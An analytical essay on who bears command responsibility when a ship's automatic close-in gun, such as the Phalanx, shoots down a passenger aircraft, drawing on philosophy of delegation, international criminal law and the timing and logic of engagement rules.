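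This is not much of a problem with a human crew, because someone on the spot still has to decide whether the rule fits the contact in front of him. A gun in automatic mode applies the same conditions without anyone making that decision. A list of engagement criteria that serves as guidance for a lieutenant therefore becomes part of the final order when the gun's computer uses it. The officers ashore who drafted the list may not have noticed the difference, since the wording can stay the same.

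Predelegation goes further than a standing order, because the superior gives away in advance a decision he would otherwise keep. Suppose a fleet commander normally decides whether his ships may fire at aircraft. He could let his captains make that decision if they come under attack or lose radio contact. He knows the conditions he set and the people he trusted, but he may not learn that they have fired until hours later. He can take the authority back only while he can still reach the captains, and he may have granted it because he expected to lose contact. Governments have faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. Filler points out that the telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile each left commanders less time and made them rely more on authority granted in advance, so computers continue an old trend.

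A person given predelegated authority also has discretion. When Ulysses Grant ordered William Sherman in April 1864 to break up the Confederate army facing him, he left the method to Sherman, who wrote back within days with a plan that showed he had understood. The captain who may fire if he loses contact may also decide not to, but a gun with fixed rules cannot make that choice or show that it has understood its orders. Setting a gun to automatic is therefore closer to issuing a standing order than to predelegating authority, except that nobody will look at the order again before it takes effect.

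In the extreme case, the superior cannot stop anything after giving the final order. The National Academies mention that Austrian forces attacked Venice in 1849 with unmanned balloons carrying explosives, and presumably the last person with any control over a balloon was the one who released it. A more recent example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that the plant's network was not connected to the internet, so the worm could not communicate with its operators once inside.

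### Ability to decide and power to decide

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make*, distinguishes the ability to decide from the power to decide. Someone with the ability can examine the options, evaluate them and choose one. Moor thought some computers could already do this, such as one that played draughts, improved with practice and eventually beat a champion. Having the power also takes authority and being in the right position to use it. Many Americans may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Some people who deny that computers really make decisions say that the users make them, and Moor replies that this confuses ability with power. We use the president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. In Moor's view, we can delegate power to a computer in the same way.

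Authority to fire is separate from skill at identifying targets. Even a gun that can tell missiles from airliners better than any sailor has no authority to fire until somebody gives it that authority. In the strait, the captain did so with a switch, and he could have done the same for a gun that was quite bad at telling missiles from airliners.

Moor therefore wants evidence of a computer's competence before it gets any power, and he thinks the kind of evidence needed depends on the type of decision. If it is clear afterwards whether a decision was correct, as with a bet on a horse, a long record of success is enough. Otherwise, as with a professor's grades, someone has to examine the reasons. Missile defence is the first type, since a contact either was a missile or was not. But missile attacks on ships are so rare that most guns have no substantial record apart from trials against target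 drones.

Moor accepts that reasons matter in such cases, even though the standard is clear. His example of a computer that gives reasons is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. It had more than 200 rules and could explain how it had used them. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. A navy could ask for something similar. While the gun was still in manual mode, its computer could list the conditions each passing contact met, and the officers could object to any list they found absurd.

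Moor would never let computers, however competent they became, decide what our basic goals and values are or which of them come first. We judge every other decision by these goals, and we want computers to serve them, so it would be foolish to let computers change them. He thought we would lose little by this prohibition, because people seldom revise their basic goals.

A warship's engagement criteria contain a judgment about how much risk to strangers the crew's safety is worth. If the staff ashore lower the speed at which a contact counts as a missile, the gun will miss fewer missiles but hit more light aircraft. Whoever picks that speed ranks one value against another, perhaps without thinking of it that way. If engineers let a program find the speed by trial and error in simulations, and scored it mainly on ships saved, the program would settle the ranking without anyone having discussed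 it. Moor's limit seems to rule this out, or at least to require that a person first decide how much weight to give a bystander's death.

Moor also writes of "our" goals as if everyone shared them. The captain and the passengers all value human life, but they would choose different numbers.

### Overriding the machine and reviewing it

Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), observes that sensible people often defer to experts. A patient who takes a good doctor's advice has not given up his autonomy. But if the doctor is drunk, rambles about the distant past and prescribes something bizarre, the patient should notice and leave. Kuflik thinks we may defer to a reliable computer on the same terms. We can let it decide a great deal, but we cannot reasonably stop checking it, so we keep oversight responsibility.

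Kuflik argues that anyone competent to judge that an expert deserved trust is also competent to judge later whether things have worked out, unless their own faculties have declined. He also doubts that fallible people could ever have good reason to believe they had built an infallible machine. Testing cannot provide that reason. Kuflik quotes the head of a software company on a module of only 100 lines that turned out to contain 38 million possible paths. Valid data could follow 500,000 of them. No navy will test every path before a ship sails, so somebody has to keep watching the system afterwards.

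People can keep final authority over a computer by situational override, which means intervening in a particular case, or by periodic review, after which they may change the computer's role or end it. Kuflik would usually restrict situational override to defined emergencies. An airline pilot should not overrule a better autopilot because he is bored or hopes to save 5% of the fuel, but he should certainly do so if the aircraft is flying straight at a mountain. The autopilot's better average record does not show that it is better in every situation, and the pilot can see some of its failures by looking out of the window.

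Moor called it a "dubious maxim" that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. He argued that if computers drove cars much more safely than people do, and accidents soared whenever people intervened, there would be a good moral case for removing the override. Kuflik thinks that he and Moor may not really disagree, because Moor also insists that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the computer is and why they are using it. This seems right, since Kuflik accepts that situational override may sometimes have to go but refuses to give up periodic review.

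In the strait, situational override would work best against failures as obvious as the mountain. If the gun swung towards a friendly ship alongside, the sailor could stop it without consulting anybody. The small passenger aircraft was a much harder case because all the figures on his screen matched the gun's assessment. Kuflik suggests that an override might require two crew members to agree, which would protect an autopilot from one confused pilot. But the same rule would effectively leave a ship with only four seconds to act without an override.

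Periodic review could have done more for the passengers. If the navy had recorded every contact for a year with its guns in manual, and then counted the civil aircraft that met the engagement criteria, staff ashore would probably have found some and could have changed the values before any gun fired. A captain at sea can hardly do this himself, but he is responsible for asking whether anyone has done it, and for leaving the gun in manual if the answer is bad enough and the danger from missiles small enough. Such a review would find only the types of traffic that happened to pass during the recording.

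### Is a veto of a few seconds a final order?

The sailor at the console could have stopped the gun but did not. He arguably authorised the shot by his silence, as a superior does under command by negation.

Suppose a bank's computer pays out money unless the manager objects. If she has two weeks and the papers are on her desk, it is fair to say she approved a payment she let through. That is no longer fair if she has four seconds and a hundred payments have already gone through that morning. Time is only part of the difference. A useful test is whether her response would have changed with the facts. If she would have stayed silent whether the payment was honest or fraudulent, we can't infer from her silence what she thought of it.

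By this test, the sailor's silence was not an order. He was still working out what the contact was when the gun fired, and he would probably have hesitated over a real missile too. Kuflik notes that operators who have nothing to do except step in during rare emergencies may become too inattentive to react quickly and skilfully, and recommends giving them something useful to do. Even attentive operators can fail to step in if they trust the machine too much. According to Kuflik, when a patient cried out during one of the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine, a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Staff could shut the machine down, but that was no use while the technician trusted it.

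The sailor's veto was still worth having, since a luckier or better-trained sailor might have saved the aircraft. But it was a safety device, like the emergency brake on a train, and passengers do not authorise the train's every movement by leaving the brake alone. The difference between allowing an attack and ordering it is a matter of degree. With two minutes, a clear camera picture and one target at a time, an operator who lets an attack go ahead has very nearly ordered it.

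A human who supervises a weapon by radio can also lose the veto if an enemy jams the signal. Miller thinks such weapons may need a setting that lets the commander decide beforehand whether they keep attacking or stop if they lose contact. A commander who chooses to let them continue has agreed to give up the veto when contact is lost, and has given the final order for whatever they attack after that.

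If the sailor's silence was not an order, the last human authorisation in the strait was the captain's, twenty minutes earlier. In that case the captain gave the final order, assuming that an order can cover a target nobody has seen, but whether he committed a crime is a separate question.

### Command responsibility in law

Lawyers use "command responsibility" in a narrower sense than sailors do. In law, it is a criminal doctrine that makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Under the navy's rule, which Pyle calls the "responsibility of command", a captain answers for everything on the ship.

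Two treaties contain the main rules. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, requires commanders to make sure that their forces know the law, to prevent, suppress and report breaches, and to begin disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Under article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse a superior who knew, or had information that should have led him to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and who did not do everything feasible within his power to prevent or repress it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although Miller notes that the country supports many of the provisions.

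Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, sets three main tests for holding a military commander criminally responsible for his forces' crimes. He must have had effective control over the forces that committed the crime. He must have known about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known, and he must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities. Civilian superiors have a little more protection, because they must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

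Suppose a gun crew shoots and kills shipwrecked sailors on Monday. The captain hears about it on Tuesday and does nothing, and on Wednesday the crew does it again. He is liable for Wednesday's killings because he controlled the crew, knew what they had done, and could have prevented the killings by taking them off the gun. He also failed to act against the crew for Monday's killings, but article 28 also requires that the crimes result from his failure to exercise proper control, and doing nothing on Tuesday cannot have caused killings on Monday. Lawyers disagree about how to apply this requirement in such cases.

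A captain cannot protect himself from liability by not asking questions. Miller explains that commanders must look for information that is reasonably available, and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. The doctrine applies at every level, up to the civilian leaders of the armed forces, so the fleet commander could be liable for the same killings if he too knew about them and did nothing.

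### A subordinate that cannot commit a crime

If the gun is in automatic mode instead of being fired by a crew, the captain controls it, perhaps better than he controls his sailors. But it is difficult to find a subordinate who has committed a crime, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and a gun has none. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, holds that the doctrine governs relations between human beings, and that machines are not part of the relationships of authority and obedience that make up a chain of command.

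Buchan and Tsagourias accept that command responsibility rests on a relationship between people, but argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon is similar enough for the doctrine to apply. They write about cyber weapons, though much of their reasoning would apply to other autonomous weapons. In their view, soldiers make their own decisions but count as subordinates because they work within an organised system through which a commander plans, directs, supervises and corrects, and an autonomous weapon works within the same system. The commander exercises general control over the whole force to keep it within the law, and specific control over particular operations. The main difference they see is that the commander controls weapons by technical means and soldiers through training, personal contact and institutions.

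The comparison between guns and lieutenants is fairly persuasive about control, but control is only one of the tests. A lieutenant who sincerely mistakes a civilian aircraft for a missile does not intend to attack civilians. He commits no war crime of that kind, so the captain cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. If the gun made the same mistake, and we ignored intent and counted its outward act as a crime because civilians died, the captain could oddly be guilty where the lieutenant's mistake would have left him innocent. Perhaps someone could defend this by arguing that captains should take special care with machines, but that would be an argument for a new offence and would not follow from the similarity between guns and lieutenants.

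The existing doctrine still covers people who use machines to commit crimes. If an officer ashore deliberately chose values that would make the guns fire at airliners, and his admiral found out and left him at his desk, a prosecutor would need no theory about machines, because the officer is the subordinate and the guns are his weapons.

### The captain's own act

A prosecutor could also charge the captain for his own acts rather than those of his subordinates. This is direct liability, which under the Rome Statute generally requires intent or knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias explain that a commander is guilty of intentionally attacking civilians if he launches an autonomous weapon to kill them or is aware that it will kill them in the ordinary course of events.

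Suppose the captain knows that a scheduled flight will descend over the strait at noon and meet the engagement criteria. If he leaves the gun in automatic because he would rather lose the airliner than risk a missile hit, he knows what will happen, and that knowledge is probably enough for guilt. Suppose instead that he has read a warning that the gun sometimes mistakes light aircraft for missiles, thinks the risk is small, and switches the gun to automatic. Lawyers call this recklessness, and Buchan and Tsagourias, citing a 2012 judgment of the International Criminal Court, say that the court's rules do not include it. The captain in the strait, who apparently never thought of light aircraft, is even further from guilt.

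Direct liability may work when a weapon attacks fixed, planned targets in a well-understood setting. One argument for turning to command responsibility is that direct liability fails when the weapon chooses among moving targets in a complicated setting, since the commander then neither intended the crime nor knew it would occur. If a prosecutor proves both kinds of liability for the same conduct, courts convict for the direct crime and treat the accused's rank as a reason for a heavier sentence.

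Other penalties do not depend on the Rome Statute. A country's own law may punish carelessness, and a navy can end a captain's career without proving any crime. Pyle thinks that this mixture of criminal law, administrative penalties and policy is imperfect but flexible enough to cover autonomous systems. That may well be true for the captain, but the passengers' families might reasonably feel that a lost promotion is too light a penalty.

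### Human control as what a commander needs

Many states in the United Nations discussions on autonomous weapons want to require "meaningful human control", but the US delegation has objected that the phrase is ambiguous. Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes to define it as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. He argues that commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger, and that the law holds them responsible for how they run the operation as a whole. He infers three requirements for the design of an autonomous weapon. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to their forces, to limit at least where and when it operates, and to find out why it did something unexpected.

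Miller considers an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it only when traffic is light, and block the road to civilians. She could then send her helicopters, whose pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians, to support the infantry in the towns. If she wanted to use the weapon closer to the towns, she would have to mark hospitals and churches as places it may not attack. In the middle of a town, she might need a person to supervise it or approve each target.

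The gun in the strait largely meets Miller's standard. The captain could switch it on for the passage and off afterwards, and an inquiry can read its rules. It is weakest on the first requirement, because nobody seems to have told the captain that a small aircraft with a dead radio could meet the criteria. If higher command misinforms a commander about a weapon's reliability, Miller would look for fault there first, although the commander is also liable if she should have known better. Under his definition, the inquiry would therefore focus on what the staff ashore knew and what they told the ships.

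The definition is less convincing as a basis for convictions. Miller cites article 86 to argue that a commander may be criminally liable for failing to take the measures needed to prevent a weapon's wrongful attack. But article 86 concerns breaches by subordinates, so he needs an argument like Buchan and Tsagourias's that the weapon is a subordinate.

Miller also considers the objection that a weapon may do something nobody could have foreseen even if the commander does everything properly. He replies that this can happen only once, and compares it with a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. The first accident is probably not a violation of the law, but the commander must then have it investigated, and she may be liable if she keeps using the bombs as before.

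This works if the second accident resembles the first. After the deaths in the strait, any captain could foresee that the gun might hit a light aircraft with a dead radio. But it might next hit a weather balloon or a rescue helicopter, and whether that is the same failure depends on how broadly one describes the failure. The problem is worse when a program has learned its behaviour, because its failures may have nothing obvious in common. Miller accepts that investigators must be able to see why such a program acted as it did. If they cannot, he thinks commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

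Filler (2026) takes a similar approach, with more ethics and less law. He argues that people control a machine when they design it, authorise it and limit what it may do, as well as when they can interrupt it. When there is no time to react at the moment of firing, responsibility moves to these earlier decisions. If a commander authorises a system to attack certain kinds of target and it stays within those limits, Filler holds that the commander has delegated the execution but remains responsible. He sees the danger in vague or careless instructions. He also argues that commanders must not use a system whose effects they cannot reliably foresee, so a simple, predictable weapon may be ethically better than a more capable one.

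Filler thinks any gap in accountability comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices rather than from the technology. That is plausible if accountability means having somebody who must answer for the deaths, because a navy can always decide who that will be. It can make the sleeping captain answer for them and remove her from her ship. But a prosecutor who wants to imprison her for a war crime still has to prove what she intended or knew, or find a subordinate whose crime she should have stopped.

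## What does a commander decide by switching a defence to automatic?

If switching the gun to automatic was the final order in the strait, the captain ordered fire on something he had never seen. Exactly what he ordered depends on how the gun gets from a radar echo to firing, and on who decided each part of that process before the ship sailed.

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose the attack the captain expected comes, and a missile flies towards the ship 5 m above the water. His gun resembles the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that US warships have carried since 1980. A U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet lists the Phalanx's automatic functions, from search and detection to "kill assessment and cease fire".

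The crew decide whether the radar is on. The radar detects a missile by its echo, but waves and birds also return echoes, so the designers chose how strong an echo must be before the computer records it. The computer then measures the echo's distance and direction. It calculates the missile's speed towards the ship from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving object causes in an echo.

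One echo could be noise, so the computer joins echoes from successive sweeps into a track, a record of one object's position and movement. The designers decide how many echoes make a track. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, describe how engineers made this choice for a system that links the radars and weapons on US aircraft carriers. Many surveillance radars need four echoes in seven sweeps. If the antenna turns once every five seconds, that takes at least 15 seconds, which is too long to wait when a missile is approaching fast. The carrier system can declare a track after two or three echoes if their Doppler speeds agree, and after one if the object is very fast and close to arriving.

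Declaring tracks sooner would normally produce more false ones, and the engineers wanted false engagements to be "many, many years" apart. The system therefore gives each track a quality score. The score starts from the logarithm, to base ten, of the expected number of hours between false tracks in those conditions. A value of 5 means one false track in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If the score is too low for automatic fire, the system waits for another echo and calculates the chance that this echo fell in the expected place by accident:

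P = 1 − (1 − A/G)^N

Here A is the size of the window in which the computer predicts the next echo will appear, G is the size of the region around the ship, and N is the number of echoes in that region per sweep. If the window covers a ten-thousandth of the region, 100 echoes give a chance of about 1%, and 1,000 echoes give nearly 10%. The designers wrote the formula and set the required score, and the computer calculates the values from current sea conditions, with little involvement from the crew.

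None of this would have helped the passengers. Engineers call a track false when there is no object there, but the aircraft in the strait was real. A better radar would only have measured the aircraft's speed and height more exactly.

The system then classifies each track. The designers decide which categories exist, such as missile, aircraft or surface craft, and which measurements put a track in each. In some systems the crew can also classify a track themselves. Many defences send out a coded radio question, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. If no answer comes, the computer cannot tell from that alone whether the object is a missile or an aircraft with a broken radio. The Phalanx apparently does not use such replies and relies on how the object moves.

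The computer then compares the track with the engagement criteria. For the Phalanx, a contact must be approaching, be heading for the ship or able to turn and hit it, and be flying between a minimum and a maximum speed. Operators can adjust the speed limits, but only within a range that the designers built in. The computer calculates in real time whether the contact could still turn and hit the ship.

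If the track meets the criteria, the gun fires 75 rounds a second. Its radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds, and the computer shifts the aim until the rounds hit the missile. No gunner could make these corrections by hand. According to General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), a manufacturer's brochure, the magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of firing.

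Finally, the computer assesses whether the target is still a threat, using a test the designers wrote. During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again because it still classed the falling drone as a threat. Rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. A person who saw the drone fall would probably have known the engagement was over.

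### What "automatic" means on different systems

The Phalanx has two main modes. In automatic, it carries out the whole process described above, though an operator can override it to break off an engagement. In manual, it does everything except fire, then recommends firing and waits for the operator. The switch therefore changes only the firing step. Even in manual, the computer has already classified the contact as a threat, and an operator who fires is approving that classification, though he can reject it.

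General Dynamics describes the Phalanx as the only gun of its kind in service that can do everything from searching to kill assessment autonomously. This claim seems to conflict with the abilities of the Goalkeeper, a Dutch 30 mm gun introduced at about the same time. Once its crew activate it, the Goalkeeper also handles the entire process and then picks the next target. Its search radar can follow up to 18 objects, which the computer ranks by priority. It can check for friendly identification, and a camera gives the operator another way to see the target.

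A captain has far more to decide with Aegis, the combat system on many American cruisers and destroyers. Scharre (2018) explains in *Army of None* that its central computer follows "doctrine statements", rules that the ship's crew write. In manual mode, a person directs the engagement of each track. A Semi-Auto statement lets the computer prepare part of the firing solution, and an Auto SM statement lets it prepare more, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Aegis fires without further authorisation only under Auto-Special, and then at whatever meets the statement's conditions. A captain can apply Auto-Special to cruise missiles and Auto SM to aircraft at the same time.

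A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts these statements months before a deployment, based on what they know about the region and its threats. The captain approves them, and only he can activate them unless he passes that authority in writing to the officer in charge of the watch. Scharre calls doctrine a way for the captain to predelegate his decisions, but because the computer applies a statement without discretion, the statement is closer to a standing order.

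When the ship arrives in its area, the crew use a key to disconnect the weapons electrically, then switch the doctrine on to see whether any ordinary traffic would make the weapons fire. This is a short version of the check that might have saved the passengers in the strait. A captain at sea can therefore do some of that check himself, if his system allows it.

Scharre also watched a crew run through the modes in a simulator under Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. Even under Auto-Special, an automatic mode, nothing could fire unless the watch officer turned a key. He kept it in the safe position until Galluch ordered him to turn it, and he turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. On another run, the crew destroyed their own missile in flight. Galluch told Scharre that he had sailed the Gulf for months with his doctrine ready but inactive.

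The Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile, has had a much simpler switch. According to the U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the computer decides which targets are hostile and in what order to engage them. Depending on the mode, it then engages them itself or waits for the operator's command, and the operator can override any automatic decision. An earlier U.S. Army manual describes how crews can also choose between automatic and manual identification. If identification is manual and engagement automatic, a person identifies the target and the computer fires. With the reverse settings, a person decides whether to fire at something the computer has labelled.

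A contractor's engineer told the army psychologist John Hawley that the rules behind Patriot's automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers this a poor fit, because Patriot works lower down, where tracks are harder to classify and identify. Early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for any other mode. Hawley complains that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the computer does.

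He also shows how a mode can change the meaning of an order. In Iraq in 2003, after one mistaken shootdown, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic. An officer who wanted to prepare for a possible missile then ordered the launchers "to ready". Because the batteries were in automatic, this was in effect an order to fire, and the launchers fired.

Other defences work the same way. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, says the navy adapted the Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* describes a completely autonomous defensive mode on Iron Dome, Israel's anti-rocket system. Some tanks carry a small radar and launchers that shoot at incoming rockets. A rocket fired from 150 m away at 200 m/s arrives in three-quarters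 of a second, so the crew must either leave such a system on automatic or do without it.

Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander who switches such a weapon to automatic removes a human decision that was never technically necessary.

### The time a person would have

The case for automatic mode depends on seconds, and a rough calculation shows how many there are. A radar near the surface cannot detect a low missile beyond the horizon. Allowing for the way the atmosphere bends radio waves, the distance in kilometres at which it can first do so is about

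d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, d is about 28 km. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers this in about 92 seconds. One at 900 m/s takes about 31.

In 92 seconds, a trained crew can report the contact, check it against the list of scheduled flights, and get the captain's decision. In Scharre's simulator, an Aegis crew in manual mode went from a new track to a launch in well under a minute, although they knew a target was coming. Galluch thinks manual control works well against one or two missiles. He worries about a watch team of ten or twelve people who are also controlling fighters and fighting small boats when several missiles come in from different directions.

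In 31 seconds, a person with authority who is already at the console can look at the computer's recommendation and approve it, but there is barely time to report to a captain elsewhere on the ship and get a considered answer. If the radar needs 15 of those seconds to establish a track, even the officer at the console has little time to question what the display shows.

The gun itself works over a much shorter distance. The Phalanx's maximum effective range is about 1,486 m, which the slower missile crosses in about 5 seconds and the faster one in about 1.7. In 5 seconds, a sailor who is expecting a missile can recognise the alarm and press a button, but he cannot learn anything new about the target. In 1.7 seconds, he might manage to press the button, but a moment's surprise would take up all of that time.

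In fact he has to decide before those intervals begin. The rounds leave the barrel at about 1,100 m/s, so they need at least 1.35 seconds to travel 1,486 m, and in that time the faster missile covers another 1.2 km. To hit that missile at the edge of the gun's effective range, the gun must open fire when the missile is still about 2.7 km away. The Goalkeeper reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from detection to kill against a missile at twice the speed of sound. It starts firing when the missile is 1,500 m away and finishes at 300 m, which takes a little under 2 seconds and leaves less than 4 between detection and opening fire.

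These numbers strongly support automatic fire at fast missiles, especially if several arrive together, but they give much less support for automatic fire at the aircraft in the strait. If the aircraft was flying at 130 m/s, or about 250 knots, it would have needed over three and a half minutes to fly in from 28 km, and about 11 seconds to cross the gun's effective range. The sailor had only a few seconds because the gun fired soon after the descending aircraft met the last criterion, and because until then he had no particular reason to look at it.

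The captain was therefore short of time against missiles but not against aircraft. On an Aegis ship, he could have let the system engage fast contacts automatically and required a person's approval to fire on anything slower than, say, 200 m/s. A slow missile would also have needed approval, but the crew would have had more time to deal with it. This arrangement is less attractive in a mass attack, when the crew is short of attention as well as time, but there was only one contact in the strait.

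### The order as a conditional rule

Written out in full, the captain's order might be to fire, while the gun is in automatic, at any track that is approaching the ship, is faster than 100 m/s, is lower than 1,000 m, is on course to pass within 1 km, and has sent no friendly identification. These values are invented, but the form is typical. An aircraft that has lost electrical power and is descending quickly towards an airfield on the shore beyond the ship could meet all of these conditions.

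| Condition | Missile | Passenger aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the ship | Yes | Yes |
| Faster than 100 m/s | 300 m/s | 130 m/s |
| Lower than 1,000 m | 5 m | 600 m |
| Will pass within 1 km | Heading straight at the ship | Will pass at 400 m |
| No friendly identification | None sent | None sent, radio dead |

The aircraft meets every condition, and the rule includes no test of whether it is a missile. Tightening any single condition would also stop the gun from firing at some real threats. A minimum speed of 150 m/s would have excluded the aircraft, but also slower weapons. A maximum height of 100 m would have excluded it too, but some missiles dive on a ship from high up, and Thomas and colleagues describe a special radar mode for detecting them. The staff could also have required positive evidence of hostility, such as signals from a missile's own radar, but then the gun would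 not fire at heat-seeking missiles that send out no such signals.

The captain's order has the form "for every track, if it meets the conditions, fire at it", which logicians call a universal conditional. It does not refer to any particular track. "Fire at this aircraft" follows from the order only with the further premise that this aircraft meets the conditions, and that premise came from the radar and the computer. Similarly, if a head teacher orders a caretaker to lock the school at six and he locks in a pupil who has fallen asleep in the library, she ordered the doors locked but made no decision about the pupil.

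Military documents can leave it unclear how far such a rule is an order rather than a permission. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for naval manuals, describes doctrine as something people enter by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". Prengaman, an engineer who writes about ship defence, reports that a NATO study proposed a missile that would operate under "automated rules of engagement". In automatic mode, the system treats a rule that would permit a sailor to fire as a command to fire.

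### What the captain chose and what nobody chose

The captain put this rule in force until he turned the switch back, and because he knew the ship's route, he also chose where it would apply. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* directive treats such limits as central. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend, or else to stop or request the operator's input. The gun in the strait met the limits on time and place, because it fired during the passage at something close to the ship.

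He also accepted some risk of hitting the wrong target to reduce the risk of losing the ship. Leaving the gun in manual or on standby would also have been a choice. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby because nobody expected an attack, and two Iraqi missiles killed 37 of its crew. But a captain can weigh these risks properly only if he knows roughly what traffic the rule will apply to, and the captain in the strait did not know this.

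He had no say in how many echoes the gun needed to make a track or what it counted as a destroyed target, and he could adjust its speed limits only as far as the designers allowed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. This is truer of Patriot than of Aegis. Scharre observes that automation on Aegis reflects the intentions of the ship's captain, whereas on Patriot it reflected those of the designers and testers, which the operators might not fully understand. An Aegis captain who switches to automatic therefore makes a much larger decision than a Patriot commander did in 2003, because the captain activates a rule that his own officers wrote and tested, while the Patriot commander adopted somebody else's.

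Nobody chose to fire at the aircraft, and perhaps nobody even chose to fire at things like it. Suppose the staff ashore set the minimum speed at 100 m/s to catch slow missiles that skim the waves, and the maximum height at 1,000 m to catch fast ones that dive. Each limit makes sense for the missile it is meant to catch, but together they also cover objects that are both slow and fairly high. Few missiles fly that way, but many light aircraft do.

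Two separate rules would have avoided this, one covering anything faster than 100 m/s below 100 m and the other anything faster than 400 m/s below 1,000 m. Both kinds of missile would still meet a rule, but the aircraft, at 130 m/s and 600 m, would meet neither. Galluch's crews test their doctrine statements together to see how they overlap. In the strait, apparently, someone could defend each limit, but nobody had checked what the limits covered in combination.

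## Are defences programmed in advance a special case?

Many people who object to autonomous weapons make an exception for the guns and missiles that defend a ship or a base. Some say that a person already made the decision when setting the rule. Others say that these weapons shoot at missiles and shells rather than people, or that nobody could react in time. People tend to offer these reasons together because all three apply to a missile flying at a warship, but each would excuse a different set of weapons. Only the first applies to an anti-personnel mine, since somebody decided beforehand that it should explode under any footstep. The case of the small aircraft in the strait is much like that of the mine, because there were people on board and the defending crew had minutes rather than seconds to look at it.

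### The decision was already made

An article in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, suggests that it may be time to stop talking about humans in, on or out of the loop. Such language implies that somebody oversees a weapon continuously, which is untrue even of conventional weapons. For example, an artillery crew that fires at a crossroads 20 km away cannot recall the shell if a bus arrives. The article instead emphasises the human judgment involved in authorising a weapon's use. On this view, the captain exercised his judgment when he turned the switch, and the gun only carried out his decision.

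This is a reasonable account of who acted, but it gives no reason to favour defences, because somebody sets the rule for every programmed weapon, including a drone that spends a week hunting for tanks. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. Supporters of an exception therefore need to show that deciding in advance is about as good as deciding at the moment of firing. That depends on how much can change between the decision and the firing.

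Suppose that ten minutes into the passage, headquarters learns that the missile warning was false, or a thunderstorm closes the usual air route and sends light aircraft across the strait. The captain now has less reason to keep the gun in automatic, but the gun still applies the same criteria. Human Rights Watch noted that the Pentagon's own directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as a possible cause of failure, along with coding errors and jamming. Ireland's delegate argued at talks in Geneva that an operator's assessment of the target gets worse the longer and farther a weapon operates (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

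The risk of shooting down a harmless aircraft depends heavily on how long the gun stays in automatic. Suppose that a harmless aircraft that meets the gun's criteria crosses the strait once every 200 hours on average. During a 20-minute passage, the chance of meeting one is about 1 in 600. During a 30-day patrol, the captain should expect 3.6 of them, and if they arrive independently, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−3.6), or about 97%. Although the captain turns the same switch and approves the same rule in both cases, he takes a small risk in the first and makes a shooting almost certain in the second unless somebody intervenes.

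Whether the captain can change his mind also matters. He can turn the switch back at any time during the passage, including in response to news that reaches the bridge, so he is responsible for leaving it on as well as for turning it on. Soldiers who lay a mine and march away can no longer disarm it if they learn something new.

A captain may rely on a classifier, a program that has learned from recorded examples to sort radar contacts into types. The captain approves a rule such as "fire at missiles", but what the program counts as a missile depends on those examples. If few of them were aircraft with dead radios, perhaps nobody ever decided how the gun should treat such an aircraft.

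Testing provides only limited assurance. Suppose engineers run the program on 10,000 recorded civil flights and it mistakes none of them for a missile. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. In a strait with 100 civil flights a day, that could mean one mistake about every 33 days. The rate could be higher still if the traffic in the strait differs from the recordings.

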